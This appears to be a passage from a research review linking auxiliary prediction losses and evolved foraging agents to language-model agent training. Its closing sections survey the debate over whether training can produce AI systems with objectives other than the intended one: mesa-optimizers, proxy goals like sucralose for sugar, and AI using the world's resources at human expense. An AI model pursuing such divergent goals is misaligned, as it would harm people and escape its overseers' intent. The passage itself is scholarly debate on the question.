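An auxiliary loss can also do serious damage. In preliminary experiments for *Wiring Matters* (2026), a robot's network learned an added task about affordances, the actions that the objects around it allow. When the gradients from this task reached the main body of the network, the robot stopped following instructions. *Wiring Matters* fixed this by blocking those gradients and passing the affordance features to the robot's policy through a separate connection. In the foragers, by contrast, learning affected behaviour only through shared weights. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) takes the milder approach of putting extra layers between the shared representation and the prediction target, so that the prediction loss constrains the representation less.

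Training can also check for conflict as it goes. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed comparing the gradients of the two losses at every step by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (∇L_main · ∇L_aux) / (|∇L_main| · |∇L_aux|)

If the cosine is zero or positive, the program updates the shared weights using both gradients. If it is negative, the program ignores the auxiliary gradient for that step. For example, suppose the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, raising θ lowers both losses, so the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, raising θ lowers the main loss but increases the auxiliary loss, so the cosine is −1.

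This closely resembles dynamic correlation. If we treat poor foraging as the main loss and prediction error as the auxiliary one, a positive cosine means a small learning step reduces both. But Du and colleagues test a single point to decide whether to take the step, whereas dynamic correlation is an average over the whole path of an agent's learning. Evolution exploits it by changing where that path starts.

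The earlier example of agents with a single weight shows the difference. Agent *a* started at −0.5, moved past the foraging peak at 0 as it learned, and scored −0.50 over its life. With the cosine test, it would have stopped learning to predict after two steps, just beyond the peak, and scored −0.33. Agent *b*, which started on the wrong side of the peak, would never have learned to predict and would have scored −1.00 instead of −3.15. The test would have protected *b* within its own lifetime, while evolution could only replace it with descendants of *a*. However, the foragers could not have used the test, because it needs the slope of the main loss and they had only a count of food eaten.

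Du and colleagues tried the test on 1,000 pairs of small grid worlds. In each pair, a teacher had learned to collect rewards worth 5 and 10 points, and a student then learned in the same world without the 10-point rewards. The student's auxiliary task was to imitate the teacher. After 10,000 steps, students that learned only from reward scored slightly more than 1 point, and those that only imitated scored 0. Students that always added the two losses scored 1 point, and those that added them only when the gradients agreed scored about 3. But when the teacher was perfectly suited to the student's world, students using the test did worse than those that always added the losses, because noise in the gradients made agreement hard to detect.

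They also proved that, with small enough steps, the method still converges to a local minimum of the main loss. It may converge more slowly than training on the main loss alone, and the test can reject a step that does harm now but would lead to better features later. Perfect agreement has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so it isn't useful either.

Researchers still use versions of the test. *GTA* (2025) applies it to language models that classify text and keeps only the reinforcement-learning loss when the gradients conflict. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether an advertisement leads to a sale, found that two methods based on gradient similarity slightly improved weak models and slightly harmed strong ones, and that good network design helped more.

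In most of these systems, both losses train the same weights directly. If a prediction step makes the agent act worse, the main loss can start to correct the damage at the next step. The foragers had no such correction during life and depended on selection instead. Researchers choose λ and drop auxiliary tasks that fail, but this selects training settings rather than starting weights, which are usually random or come from earlier training. To copy the foragers' setup, a developer would have to train many models with different starting weights on prediction alone, keep the starting weights of those that then acted best, mutate them, and repeat.

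### Language models trained on the wrong observations

Some recent work with language models is closer to the foragers, because the models train on prediction without being rewarded for acting well. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a model learns to predict what will follow an action, such as the error message after entering an invalid date on a booking site. It then learns which actions to choose, using the same weights for both tasks. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model for accurate predictions. This raised its accuracy from 16.8 to 76.2 per cent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

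*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested whether a model that acts better after this kind of training does so because it understands its environment better. In ALFWorld, Che, Yan and colleagues rewarded one copy of a small model (seven billion parameters) for predicting the true next observation, a second for matching a real observation from some other point in the data, and a third at random. The table gives the results when the game supplied a list of possible actions.

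| Training | Predictions judged correct | Single attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction than it had been before training, yet it kept 89 per cent of the gain in single attempts. The model trained with random rewards kept 73 per cent. Without the list of actions, the copy trained on true observations solved 53 per cent of tasks, while the other two copies solved 71 and 74 per cent.

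Harvey raised the same possibility about the foragers, that training itself might help regardless of what the agent learned. He would have been largely right about this language model, although the cause can't be recovery from mutation. The share of steps the model spent repeating cycles of observations and actions fell from a quarter before training to 2 to 3 per cent afterwards in all three conditions. The share of steps on which it failed to carry out any action also fell, from 63 per cent to between 14 and 20. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting faults that a larger model might not have had.

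The mutated foragers reacted differently to a changed target, and ate less when they had to predict the anticlockwise angle. Selection had fitted their ancestors' weights to the original task, but nothing had fitted the language model's weights to true observations in this way, which may be why false ones did it so little harm.

The content of the predictions may matter more when researchers choose it well. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the next observation often leaves out the information the agent most needs. They had the model state what it needed to understand before acting, searched its past experience for relevant evidence, and turned that evidence into training targets. These targets worked better than next-observation prediction. Mismatched targets of the same kind would be a useful control here too.

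### The argument from evolution to AI risk

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people use contraception and care about many things besides having children. Some writers on AI risk conclude that training an AI system for one objective may likewise produce a system that pursues another.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made this argument precise. They call the training process the base optimizer. If the trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained for. In their main example, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Humans rarely care how common their genes become, and they can do very badly by that measure when they use new means to pursue what they do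 care about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts their example that humans evolved a taste for sugar and now like ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that developers can reward only outward signs of helpfulness, such as a user's approval, and that a system with more power than it had in training might then satisfy its preferences with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die as a side effect, because such systems would use the world's resources for their own ends.

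Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that AI training lacks the structure that made evolution go wrong. Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* responds to the claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. Pope argues that evolution could adjust only the starting point of each brain's learning, and that death then erased nearly everything the brain had learned. Another posting of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, adds that the brain takes billions of learning steps for each step of evolution. Developers instead train one large model directly. An earlier essay, *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it.

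Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply similarly to the book. They think gradient descent resembles learning in a human brain, because both change the connections that produce behaviour. If a child grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, we can predict fairly well what the child will come to believe.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the contrast but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, notes that natural selection had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA. A complete guide to seeming friendly would not fit, so selection produced people who really were friendly, which was simpler. Gradient descent sets billions of numbers directly and can store a vast range of friendly-sounding patterns, so it has less need to produce real friendliness.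 The size of the genome therefore doesn't settle the question. Finer control makes behaviour in training more predictable, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but the same behaviour could still come from different motives.

Others dispute which comparison fits. Buckman observes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that a network learns in a separate training phase from far more text than any person reads, while people can pick up a skill from a few examples. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes comparing training with animal breeding, because the breeder decides which traits to favour. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that evolution may still be evidence about other things even if we can fully explain one episode of human history.

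### What the foragers can add

None of these writers appears to discuss the forager simulations, so the comparison here is an inference from the experiments.

The foragers have the structure that Pope says AI training lacks, with 5,000 learning steps in each life for every step of the outer process. They also lack the narrow genome, because evolution can change every one of their weights. If Pope is right, the simulations are poor evidence about AI training, whether their results seem reassuring or worrying.

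The foraging results do show that a mismatch between the two objectives is not enough to cause failure. The best learners still ate about as much as the best non-learners, because selection continually removed agents whose learning made them forage badly. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern, in which a slow process that acts on real outcomes can keep a fast but biased learner in check. This works only while the slow process continues to act, and learning to predict did harm foragers whose ancestors had evolved without learning.

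AI developers also run a slow outer process when they test models and abandon training methods that turn out badly. But they compare far fewer candidates than the 5,000 agents in one of Carse and Oreland's runs, and they can reject only the failures their tests reveal.

The argument from evolution is mainly about what happens when conditions change, which Nolfi, Elman and Parisi did not test. A good test would change how the world responds to the agents' moves, for example by making each turn 180 degrees instead of 90, and compare learners with non-learners while selection was switched off. Adding tokens that the agents sensed as food but that earned them nothing would be a weaker test. Learners and non-learners would both head for the tokens, just as people eat sucralose, so the mistake would not come from having a separate lifetime objective. The existing evidence doesn't settle whether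 learning would help or harm the foragers in the first test. The anticlockwise task harmed them, but some of Godzik and colleagues' robots recovered from a change of wall colour by continuing to learn to predict.

The foragers also lack goals of the kind the argument is about, since they do not choose their moves to reduce their prediction error. A forager that did could stand still, predicting almost perfectly and eating nothing. The foragers are not mesa-optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because their networks turn inputs into moves without searching for ways to achieve anything. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird came closer, since it planned its moves to collect reward, but the experimenters had searched for a reward that led it to eat more worms.
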